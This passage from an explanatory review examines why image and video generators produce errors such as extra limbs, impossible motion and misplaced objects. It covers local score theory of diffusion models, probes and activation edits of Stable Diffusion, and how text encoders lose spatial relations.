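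These findings are compatible with the successful edits. The network represents the board and uses it to choose legal moves, which is all that its training required. It is much less likely to use the board for anything else. The evidence is therefore strong for presence and use, as defined earlier, but weak for generality. A video generator could likewise represent a cup well enough to draw the next frame without representing what the cup would do on a tilting surface.

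### Errors where the data are thin

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested directly whether errors cluster where training examples are scarce. They trained a model with 350 million adjustable numbers on 200 simulated tasks, including arcade games and robot arms. The model receives past frames and an action, such as moving a paddle, and generates what happens next. They describe three types of failure, all of which can look convincing:

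- In a perceptual hallucination, the part of the model that compresses pictures distorts the scene before anything moves. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training set.
- When the model ignores actions, it produces a plausible future that stays much the same whatever the player does.
- In a diverging scene, something impossible happens as the video continues, as when the ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point.

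Hansen and Wang predicted errors in generated video with three signals that require no labels. The first is how much a predicted latent changes when it is turned into a picture and compressed again. The second is how far the clean-sample estimate moves between later denoising steps. The third is how much the results differ when the model generates the same moment from several random starts. Busy scenes raise all three numbers, so the researchers divided each by the amount of motion in the scene. On about 9,000 new clips, each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with the error.

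The correlation alone doesn't show that scarce data cause the errors, since rare situations may also be harder to draw. Changing the data is a better test. Some tasks had far more frames than others, so the researchers continued the training with equal time for every task. This improved all three signals and made the videos somewhat more accurate, by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of picture quality. But on ten tasks that the model had never seen, it did as badly as before, because rebalancing the data adds no examples of new tasks. On those tasks it was more than 12 decibels worse than a program that just repeats the last frame.

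New examples worked much better. With 50 recorded episodes of each new task, chosen by seeking out situations where the first signal predicted errors, the model became 3.0 decibels better than the frame-repeating program. With 50 episodes of human play, it became 3.9 decibels better.

Much of the failure on new tasks came from the compressor. When the researchers used 50 episodes of random actions to retrain only the part that predicts what happens next, the model remained 11.3 decibels worse than the frame-repeating program. When they retrained the compressor too, the model became 2.7 decibels better than that program. The original model had mainly failed to encode what was on the screen, though someone who watched its videos might have concluded that it represented nothing about how the new games worked.

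Hansen and Wang call hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue". Their experiments support this for their own model, but the orbit studies show that a lack of data isn't always the problem. Vafa's network trained on 10 million solar systems and still had a poor map of space. Changing how it received the data helped, while more of the same data might not have.

### From small models to large ones

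Experiments in toy worlds show that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, and that a map read from a model can be incoherent. They can't show how often either happens in a generator trained on a large share of the world's video.

Broad training removes some gaps between familiar and new cases. Hansen and Wang's compressor scored 38 decibels for how accurately it reproduced single frames from familiar tasks, but only 17 on new ones. A general-purpose compressor from Alibaba's Wan 2.1, trained on vastly more data, scored between 36 and 37 on both, without having trained on either set of tasks. A large video generator's training data also includes red squares as well as red balls, so the generator is less likely to treat colour as a guide to shape.

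Other gaps remain after broad training. Kang and colleagues further trained Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on internet video, on their videos of balls moving at constant speed. Its error was 0.05 within the training range and 0.91 outside it, both higher than for a model trained only on the ball videos. They attribute the higher errors to the difference between internet video and plain coloured discs. Other researchers have since probed the activations of large video models on Kang's data.

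*Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) reports a similar failure in a more natural setting, using a version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's large video model, adapted to simulate falling objects. When the ground was removed from the scene, the objects often stayed in the air. A rival simulator that keeps an explicit three-dimensional record of the objects produced consistent motion, although neither model had trained on scenes without a ground. The adapted Cosmos had evidently linked the end of a fall more to a position in the picture than to the presence of a floor.

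Large language models can fail in this way even when they have the relevant knowledge. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and ten values of the gravitational force, then asked for the missing values. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three 2025 models could have stated Newton's law on request, so they probably either didn't recognise that it applied or couldn't do the arithmetic.

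The way a model generates video may matter as much as its size. Kang's models processed all the frames of a clip together. *ViDecide* (November 2026) compared that method with generating one frame at a time, using models trained to solve puzzles on video. In one puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets, and the training examples had at most three boxes. In another the player joins matching dots on a grid, and the training grids were at most eight by eight. On puzzles with four or five boxes, or a nine-by-nine grid, the models that processed all frames together solved almost none, while those that worked frame by frame solved 32% to 51%. Further training raised those rates to between 38% and 74%.

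Some of those solutions were longer than any video in the training set, so the models can't have copied them whole. A bigger puzzle consists of familiar moves in a new order, so it is more like Kang's new combinations of objects than like a ball at an unfamiliar speed. But the comparison used the same puzzles for both methods, and the large difference in results suggests that some of the failures in Kang's experiments may come from generating all the frames at once rather than from learning from video.

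## Why correct parts can make an incorrect whole

Extra limbs may come from the way a generator computes a picture, regardless of what it has learned about bodies. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) derives a formula for what a simple diffusion model should draw if each pixel depends only on a small patch around it. The formula contains no anatomy, yet it produces trousers with three legs from the same starting noise as trained networks do.

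Their starting point was a puzzle about training. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would never draw anything new.

### Why a perfect model would only copy

Let x be a noisy training picture, with a and b as the proportions of clean picture and noise at a given step, and let p(x) be the probability density of noisy pictures at that step. The score function gives the direction in which to change x so that log p(x) rises fastest:

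s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Here ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to every pixel value in x. The score carries the same information as the clean-sample estimate x̂₀, because

s(x) = (a x̂₀ − x) / b²

Following the score therefore means moving towards a faded copy of the estimate.

Training penalises squared errors. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each of them is. Every noisy picture in training comes from some training picture y, so the perfect estimate is

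x̂₀ = Σ w(y) y

w(y) = exp(−‖x − ay‖² / 2b²) / Σ exp(−‖x − az‖² / 2b²)

Both sums run over all the training pictures, which are called y in the first sum and z in the denominator. Dividing by the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. ‖x − ay‖² is the squared difference between x and the faded training picture, added up over all pixels. A training picture gets more weight the closer its faded version is to x.

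At first the noise is so strong that many training pictures have similar weights, so the estimate is a blur. A small step towards the blur brings x slightly closer to some of these pictures than to others. Their weights rise, which pulls x closer still, until a single picture has nearly all the weight and the model outputs a copy of it. Real generators copy only sometimes, so the scores they learn must differ systematically from the perfect one.

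### What changes when each pixel depends on a patch

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. As a result, each output pixel depends only on a limited patch around it (locality), and the network treats all positions alike (translational equivariance), at least away from the edges.

To find the best score that such a network can compute, let xᵢ be the value of pixel i and Nᵢ the noisy patch centred on it. The network has to use one function f for every position, and training adjusts f to minimise

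Σᵢ E[(f(Nᵢ) − sᵢ(x))²]

where sᵢ(x) is the perfect score at pixel i and E is the average over noisy pictures. For any particular patch, the best value of f is the average of the perfect score over all the places where that patch could occur. Noisy patches come from training patches just as noisy pictures come from training pictures, so the answer has the same form as before:

f(Nᵢ) = (1/b²) Σ wᵢ(q) (a q₀ − xᵢ)

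wᵢ(q) = exp(−‖Nᵢ − aq‖² / 2b²) / Σ exp(−‖Nᵢ − ar‖² / 2b²)

Now q stands for a patch from any position in any training picture, and q₀ is the value of its central pixel. Both sums run over all such patches, written r in the denominator. The proportions a and b are unchanged.

The perfect model has one set of weights for the whole picture, so all its pixels move towards the same training picture. The local formula gives each pixel its own set, so one pixel can move towards a patch from one training picture while a distant pixel moves towards a patch from another.

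Locality lets the model mix patches, and equivariance, which means treating all positions alike, lets a patch appear in a new place. Equivariance alone would not produce this effect, because a model with no other limit could only draw training pictures shifted sideways, up or down.

### A row of six pixels

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the formula with a training set of one all-black picture and one all-white picture. A single row of six pixels is enough to follow the arithmetic. Black is −1, white is +1, and the ends of the row are joined so that pixels 1 and 6 are neighbours.

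With only these two training rows, the weighted average simplifies to

x̂₀ = tanh(aS / b²)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. For the perfect model, S is the sum of all six noisy values. For a local model with three-pixel patches, S is the sum of the values of a pixel and its two neighbours. The table shows both estimates for one noisy row, at a step where a = 0.6 and b = 0.8.

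| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Estimate from the whole row | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Estimate from three pixels | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.73 | −0.51 | −0.94 | −0.44 |

The whole row adds up to 0.5, slightly more white than black, so the perfect model moves every pixel towards white and ends with the all-white training row. The local model moves the first three pixels towards white and the last three towards black. Later steps strengthen the split, and the row ends up half white and half black, unlike either training row.

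Each pixel still has the best value that its patch allows. For example, pixel 3 ends up white with one white and one black neighbour, and the closest training patch to white-white-black is white-white-white, which has a white centre. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, in general, if the denoising settles, every pixel in the finished picture equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

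In the row, this means each pixel needs at least one neighbour of its own colour. Twenty rows of six pixels satisfy that condition, and only two are in the training set. With 32 pixels, about 4.9 million rows satisfy it. This freedom to combine parts lets a generator draw both new pictures and impossible ones.

### How well the formula predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a UNet, on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces, animals and everyday objects. They then gave the formula and each network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel, measuring agreement with r², where 1 is a perfect match.

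For the ResNets, the median was between 0.94 and 0.96 on all four sets of pictures. The perfect model, which only copies, reached between 0.42 and 0.68. The UNets matched slightly less well, with medians from 0.89 to 0.93. For the UNet trained on faces, a version of the formula that uses only training patches from the same position matched best, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every portrait.

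The theory doesn't predict how large the patches should be. For each step, Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size that best matched the network's output on separate samples. This partly helps the formula match the network, but a handful of patch sizes can't encode 100 different pictures. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* independently found that combining local denoisers reproduces much of what trained networks do.

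### Three-legged trousers

The best patch size starts large and shrinks as denoising proceeds. It is below about five pixels for roughly the last third of the process and ends at three. The pictures are 32 pixels wide, so by then a pixel on one side of a garment has no direct influence on the other side.

The networks trained on clothes drew trousers with too many or too few legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same faults from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute these faults to the small patches in the late steps. Whether a grey smudge sharpens into a leg depends on the few pixels around it, and those pixels don't show how many legs the trousers already have. A third leg has normal edges and fabric, so it fits its surroundings as well as the other two.

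The large patches in the early steps don't prevent extra limbs, probably because the picture is still too noisy to settle the number of legs. Coarser properties can be settled by then. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, prove that a diffusion model restricted to weighted sums of pixels reproduces only the average of the training pictures and the correlations between pairs of pixels. When they restricted such a model further, its faces lost their sharp edges but kept their broad shapes and main colours. They also cite earlier work showing that most diffusion models behave almost like this while the noise is strong. A generator could therefore get a scene's light and colour right early on, and with them much of its mood, before the small patches in the late steps produce an extra arm.

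Small patches don't isolate distant pixels completely, since information can travel a little further with every step. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) measured this in small convolutional models. Early in denoising, the information that two pixels share spreads like ink in still water, taking four times as long to go twice as far. Coordinating a shirt's two sleeves is therefore slow, and the late steps leave little time for it.

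### Samples that fall between the examples

The score a network learns can also differ from the perfect score because it is too smooth. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, the modes of the data. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell between neighbouring modes, where there were no training examples.

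The formula from the black and white rows shows how this can happen. If each data point is a single pixel, either −1 or 1, the perfect estimate is tanh(ax/b²). When b is 0.1, the estimate jumps from −0.76 to 0.76 as x goes from −0.01 to 0.01. A network whose output changes more gradually will give in-between estimates for a wider range of x, and some samples will end up between −1 and 1. When Aithal's team replaced the network's score with the true one, no samples fell in the gaps between modes. Such samples also became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps, or a greater distance between two modes.

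The team next tested counting. Each training picture had three columns, reserved for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared with a probability of one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. The team then plotted the activations of the network's narrowest layer in two dimensions. Pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom, which suggests that the network was blending the two cases in its activations. Such plots distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with single numbers. Locality would also predict repeated squares, since a small patch at the bottom of a column doesn't show whether the top already has a square.

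Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The photographs showed the whole hand, so these errors can't be explained by cups or sleeves hiding some of the fingers in the training data, which people often blame for bad hands.

The model's estimates of the clean sample varied more from step to step for faulty pictures than for good ones. A filter based on this removed 80% of the faulty hands and kept 81% of the good ones. The paper puts this result under the heading "Diffusion Models know when they Hallucinate", which is too strong. An unstable estimate shows that the network's output was sensitive at that point, which can happen even if the network does not represent the number of fingers.

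### Attention and wider views

Most current image generators use attention, which lets every part of a picture influence every other part directly and so removes the limit that the local formula depends on. Kamb and Ganguli still compared the formula with an existing UNet with attention, trained on the small pictures of objects and animals. The formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying model. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have turned part of the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object, with a smoother background.

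*Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer. The derivation adds a second term to the score at each pixel, based on similar patches elsewhere in the picture. Finn and colleagues tested the theory on pictures that pair four coloured squares with four others according to a code that changes from picture to picture. If red is paired with blue once, it must be paired with blue throughout that picture. They found that networks with attention followed the code more consistently than a purely convolutional one.

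But a network that can use the whole picture may not do so. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a UNet with attention on pictures of 16 brackets, each with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right brackets. The network soon drew clear brackets, but only half of its pictures followed the rule, the rate expected by chance.

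This rule is hard to learn gradually. Knowing 14 of the brackets doesn't help predict the fifteenth, and the last one can be predicted only from all 15 others. A network gains nothing by starting to take one other bracket into account, so training doesn't reinforce that change. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this for a small network.

In a second test, each training picture had four digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. A diffusion transformer, which relies on attention throughout, eventually got about 90% of its sums right, compared with 21% for the UNet. However, it did so by reproducing combinations from its training set, which left out 200 of the 670 valid ones. Fewer than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed one of those 200.

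Lu's team also measured how much the estimate for one symbol depends on that symbol's own region versus the rest of the picture. The dependence was mostly local when the networks broke the rules, and it became less local as the transformer started to copy. Two commercial-scale generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, also showed strong local dependence when drawing text. That fits with misspellings made of well-formed letters, such as the "SMAKESPEARE" that GPT-5 drew. But the small models had no prompt specifying what to write, and the letters in real words predict one another far better than the brackets do.

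Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the images, in which nearby pixels are strongly correlated. They found similar local patterns in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutions. Levine and Weiss reply that the data can't be the whole explanation. They trained variants of one UNet on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version generated new and fairly realistic faces, a version with a wider view of the image copied the photographs, and one with a narrower view produced badly distorted faces. A version with the standard view but fewer channels produced blurred faces. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats such explanations as complementary, because a network's design determines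 which functions it can compute and training selects one of them.

### Prompts and larger models

The local formula does not cover detailed text prompts, which can supply information that a patch lacks. If the prompt mentions two people, for example, every part of the picture can in principle use that number. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studied a simpler kind of instruction, a list or map of where objects should appear. The training pictures contained one to three simple objects.

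A model that received the objects' locations as a map could draw up to seven objects. A model trained on the same pictures but given the locations as a list failed beyond three. A third model, whose training labels gave the location of only one object per picture, could draw no more than two. Bradley then rebuilt the third model so that each pixel depended only on nearby pixels and nearby instructions, and it could draw up to nine.

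Locality improved the content here because the objects in these scenes were almost independent. Ignoring the other eight objects was a good way to draw the ninth. The same restriction would make the legs of a pair of trousers worse, because they depend on each other.

Bradley also tested Stable Diffusion XL with a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat, in that order from left to right. Each word had nearly the same influence everywhere in the picture, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places. Its activations were less similar for concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style (0.27 to 0.33 on average), than for concepts of the same kind, such as two animals (0.41 to 0.47). This would make it easier to combine a watercolour style with a cat than to keep a cat separate from a dog. Bradley calls the results for this model only suggestive.

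The theory of large generators remains incomplete. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the local account to models that work on discrete symbols but leaves attention for later work. Kamb's talk *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models* reports that the formula also predicts the output of more powerful models early in their training. That agrees with Lu's finding that networks start out local, but it doesn't establish how a fully trained commercial generator draws a hand. The five-pixel limit applies to pictures 32 pixels wide, and we can't assume it holds for large pictures or latents.

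### What an extra leg says about the network

The sceptic is largely right about a small convolutional network that behaves like the formula. No late step in its computation uses the number of legs, so the network has no working model of trousers as a whole. But it draws each leg with a plausible shape and texture, so the error doesn't show that the network lacks information about the parts.

A probe could still make it look as if the local model uses the overall balance of black and white in the row of pixels. A weighted sum over the whole row gives that balance exactly, so a linear probe can decode it even though the model doesn't use it to compute any pixel. Running the same probe on the raw input would expose the mistake, because the probe would do just as well there.

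Correct pictures from such a network are also weak evidence that it represents the whole. The same local computation produces trousers with two legs and trousers with three, depending on the noise. A coherent picture therefore supports the claim that a model represents the whole only if combining local patches would rarely produce that picture by chance.

Generators with attention are harder to judge. Attention lets one limb influence another, so an extra arm could appear because training left that path unused, or because the network used it and something else went wrong. To help distinguish these cases, researchers could paint a third arm into a half-finished, noisy picture and check whether the clean-sample estimate for the other two changes. If the model starts to remove one of them, it is using information about the whole body. If the estimates for those two arms stay the same across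 many such pictures, the local explanation becomes much more likely for that model.

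## Looking for scene layout inside image models

Attention lets an image generator relate distant parts of a picture, but the generator still may not represent where things are in the scene. Researchers have looked for representations of scene layout in the activations of image generators, mostly early versions of Stable Diffusion, which are dated but open for anyone to inspect.

### Depth and foreground

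Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on captioned pictures without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and used two other networks to label the finished pictures. MiDaS estimated how far away each point was, and TRACER marked the objects that stood out from the background. Chen's team then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations of Stable Diffusion's attention layers.

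They scored the foreground probes with the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted region A with the labelled region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For depth, they used root mean squared error, where lower is better. As controls, they probed a copy of the denoising network with random weights and the separate network that converts between latents and pixels.

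| Activations probed | Foreground, step 5 | Foreground, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Latent-to-pixel network | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network, random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The low scores with random weights show that the probes weren't working out the layout by themselves. Depth was also hard to read from the latent-to-pixel network, even once the picture was finished, so the denoising network adds information about depth that isn't obvious in the latent.

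The probes worked well by step 5, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. MiDaS failed on the partly denoised pictures until step 11. The comparison is a little unfair because MiDaS was trained on clean pictures. Running MiDaS on the clean-sample estimate would have been a stronger baseline, because that estimate contains much less noise than the picture at the same step.

The choice of pictures limits what the probes show about mismatch errors. MiDaS and TRACER are unreliable on malformed pictures, so Chen's team discarded the visibly corrupted ones, about a tenth of the total, and further exclusions left 617. The results therefore show that the network represents a layout when the picture comes out well, but not what it represents when the picture goes wrong.

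### Moving an object by editing activations

To test whether the generator uses this layout, Chen's team tried to move objects. They shifted the foreground mask of each of the 371 test pictures by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in five different ways. Then they generated the picture again from the same prompt and noise. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted mask, then let the generator continue.

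The objects mostly moved. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted mask and the foreground of the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the edit. The unedited score is well above zero because a large object still overlaps with its own shifted outline. A similar edit to the depth representation in the first three steps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

These edits are strong evidence that Stable Diffusion's activations contain a scene layout that affects what it draws, and that the model isn't only imitating how images look. Given the score of 0.69, other factors may also influence where objects go.

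In another test, the team copied an object's depth map elsewhere in the scene and increased the copy's distance. A second object appeared there and looked farther away. But the team had shrunk the copy by hand to match perspective, so the test doesn't show whether the generator would have made the distant object smaller without that change.

### When layout and style settle

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, examined the same generator but looked for the positions of particular objects. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at any point in the picture. They labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active, then used the labels to predict where the objects named in new prompts would appear.

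At the first of 50 steps, the predicted regions already overlapped the final ones, with an average IoU of about 0.26. The clean-sample estimate shows nothing recognisable at that stage, which partly answers the objection to Chen's comparison with MiDaS. The match is still rough, though, and some of it may come from common patterns such as the main subject being in the middle.

Tinaz's team also edited the features. To put a dog in the top left quarter, for example, they strengthened the dog features there and suppressed them elsewhere. This worked when they made the edits in the early steps, but not later. When they tried to move a large book halfway through, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the target area turned into another book.

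Style took shape later than layout. Strengthening a cartoon feature early in generation rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. Halfway through, the same edit made the image look like a cartoon and left the objects in place. Near the end, it changed only fine texture.

If other generators work this way, they can give a faulty layout a convincing finish, because the style develops after the objects' positions are fixed. The network could even represent the faulty layout accurately throughout without correcting it. But a cartoon look differs from a mood, and a scene's broad light and colours may settle earlier. The evidence also covers only a few objects and styles in one generator from 2022.

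### Surfaces and light from a few added weights

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, looked for more detailed information about scenes. They tried to recover depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (a surface's own colour, apart from the light on it) and shading. Instead of a probe, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's weights W alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices, U and V. For an input a, the layer's output becomes

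o = Wa + UVa

Training adjusts only the added weights, U and V, until the generator turns a picture into a map of, say, its surface normals. In the smallest version for Stable Diffusion, these weights were 0.04% of the model, and 250 labelled pictures were enough to train it to produce believable maps.

Those figures suggest that the generator already contained the information and the added weights only extracted it. Du's comparison with other methods makes this less certain. The table shows the average error in surface direction, in degrees, on real photographs.

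| Method | 250 labelled pictures | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Added weights (LoRA) | 27.7 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Retraining the whole network | 34.4 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 27.4 |

With 250 pictures, the added weights did only slightly better than the probe. With 4,000, they did much better, while the probe hardly improved. Du and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across the network, so a probe on one layer misses most of it. But the added weights alter attention layers throughout the network, so they could also have learned to compute surface directions from other things the network represents. Even the smallest version has about 400,000 adjustable numbers, roughly 300 times as many as Chen's largest depth probe.

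The same training failed on a network with random weights, so the added weights can't recover surface normals (the directions surfaces face) on their own. But this control doesn't show whether the original network already represents normals or only has features that make them easy to learn. DINOv2, a network that analyses images and doesn't generate them, did about as well as Stable Diffusion with a similar adaptation (an error of 19.7 degrees against 20.3). Recovering normals from a generator therefore doesn't prove that it uses them to draw, and Du's team acknowledges that this remains unclear.

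More recent image editors can produce such maps without any added weights. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, asked three of them to turn photographs of rooms into depth maps and normal maps. FireRed-Image-Edit's normals were off by 17.7 degrees on average, about the same as those of Vision Banana, a generator trained for such tasks. LongCat-Image-Edit's were off by 67.9 degrees, often because it drew a stylised picture instead of a normal map. Yet it produced the best depth maps of the three on the same photographs, with 82% of points within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth once the researchers had corrected the overall scale. Its bad normals are therefore poor evidence of whether it represents the geometry of a room.

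These results make it less likely that Du's added weights supplied most of the geometry. An editor trained on depth or normal maps could have learned the conversion directly, so the evidence would be stronger if the editors' training data contained none. The editors also start from photographs whose geometry is already right, whereas a generator working from a prompt has to create it.

### Relations lost in the text encoder

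A layout can also go wrong before the image network starts. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers (vectors), and these are the image network's only information about the prompt.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that DALL-E 2 often used one word in a prompt for two things in the picture. Asked for a bat flying over a baseball stadium, it drew both the animal and the wooden bat in 11 of 12 pictures. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. Over six such pairs of prompts, the stray property appeared in 97% of pictures, compared with 15% when the researchers changed the word that caused it. They had chosen the prompts to provoke the error, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. They couldn't tell whether the encoder or the image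 network caused it.

The encoder was a plausible source of the errors. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested encoders that compress a whole caption into one vector, as DALL-E 2's does. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from these vectors. With vectors from the larger version of CLIP, a widely used encoder, the language model exactly recovered 82% of captions like "an orange cat" and 48% of those like "a cat and a dog". The figure was 18% for captions like "a cat to the left of a dog" and below 1% for those like "a cat on the right and a dog on the left".

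A single vector can hold this information, because an encoder the team trained for the purpose allowed 93% of captions to be recovered. CLIP evidently doesn't preserve it in a form the language model could decode. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone, as the early probes of Othello models showed. But the full vision-language models also had trouble matching pictures to the kinds of caption that the language model couldn't reconstruct.

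Many later generators, including Stable Diffusion, receive a vector for each token, so they aren't limited to a single summary. One word's vector can still pick up meaning from another word. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) generated images from the vector for one word after blanking out the rest. The vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produced a pool table.

The team then collected 110 prompts in which the context makes an ambiguous word clear to people but the generator drew the wrong thing. In 93% of cases, the word's vector was already wrong, and encoding the word with only its immediate modifiers gave the right meaning. Replacing the faulty vector with this cleaner one cut the error rate from 79% to 20% in one version of the generator FLUX, and from 94% to 14% in another. Google's Nano Banana still has the same problem.

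In these cases the image network drew what the encoder's output described, so the pictures are poor evidence that the network lacks a model of the scene. But this explains only some errors. In ordinary prompts, Kaplan's team found traces of one item in another's vector in only 11% of pairs, and some of those traces did no harm. Errors such as an extra leg or a misdirected shadow usually don't come from an ambiguous word.

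### How a network places one object above another

Even with a good encoding of the prompt, the image network still has to turn "above" into a position. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced this process in small models they trained. Each picture showed two coloured shapes in one of eight arrangements, such as a red square above and to the left of a blue circle.

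In one version of the model, every word had a fixed random vector combined with a code for its position in the prompt. An attention layer has several heads, each computing its own pattern of influence. One head in this model responded to the relation word and produced a gradient across the canvas. For "above", the gradient was strongest at the top. It appeared at the first step, before the picture contained anything, and marked where the first object should go. A head in a later layer then supplied the shape there.

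Cutting the first head off from the relation word reduced accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%, while cutting off other heads had almost no effect. The team also gave the second head a blank canvas that carried only the first head's output. The second head responded to the word "square" at the marked locations, as their account predicts.

A second version used T5, an existing text encoder that mixes information from the whole sentence into every word's vector. This model barely used the relation word. It took the relation mainly from the second shape's vector, and masking that vector cut accuracy on relations by 50%. When Wang's team subtracted the part of the vector that stood for "lower left" and added three times the part for "upper right", the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

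Both versions did well on prompts like those in their training data, but adding "the" before the second object reduced the T5 version's accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, while the random-vector version went from 84% to 86%. The T5 version still matched shapes with the right colours, in 89% of pictures with the extra word and 82% without it. But with the extra word, it placed the first object an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second, in pictures 128 pixels wide, although the prompts asked for left and right equally often.

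The network had a working mechanism for spatial relations, but a harmless word in the prompt disturbed the input to that mechanism. Someone who saw only these pictures could easily conclude that the network had never learned spatial relations. This is direct evidence that a model can draw objects well but arrange them wrongly because it processed the prompt incorrectly.

The mechanism is also quite limited. The gradient depends on the prompt and on positions in the canvas, so it places objects as instructed but doesn't account for how they fit together. It wouldn't help a model draw trousers with the right number of legs, because prompts don't usually mention it.

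It is uncertain how far these findings extend to large generators. Wang's team briefly examined PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained on ordinary pictures. It had real success arranging only 8 of 30 pairs of objects, though a few of its heads seemed to be involved in placing them. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced chains of features through larger diffusion transformers and found that the computation depends mainly on the prompt at first, then increasingly on the picture itself. They also identified possible mechanisms for attaching properties to the right objects, and explanations, testable by intervention, for recurrent errors.

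### Shadows and the scene as a whole

A generator can represent depth well and still make the shadow and perspective errors that let Sarkar's classifiers pick out generated pictures. A chair's shadow can point the wrong way without changing the depth of any surface, so a perfectly accurate depth probe could miss the error. Perspective depends on depth, but Chen's best depth probe predicted only a 16 by 16 grid of values for the whole picture, which is too coarse to reveal a slightly bent wall.

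Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, probed for shadows directly. They added noise to real photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion and averaged the activations over marked regions. A linear classifier then used the absolute difference between the averages for an object and a shadow to judge whether the shadow belonged to that object or to another one. Similar classifiers judged whether one object supported another, which of two regions was farther away, and whether two surfaces lay in the same plane. The classifiers did well on all of these tasks, but less well on identifying materials and on recognising parts of a partly hidden object.

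The generator's activations therefore contain information about which shadow goes with which object. This weakens the claim that the generator represents shadows only as dark patches. But each question concerned a single pair of regions, and every shadow was real, so the classifier never had to detect that a shadow was wrong or that two shadows implied different light sources. It could often succeed by detecting that a shadow touches the feet of the person who casts it.

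Correct lighting and perspective depend on the whole scene, so a model can represent each pair of objects correctly and still get them wrong. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a 2025 paper on prompts with several requirements, describes the same pattern in the arrangement of objects, where "pairwise relations hold locally while global arrangement fails". The local score theory shows one way this can happen.

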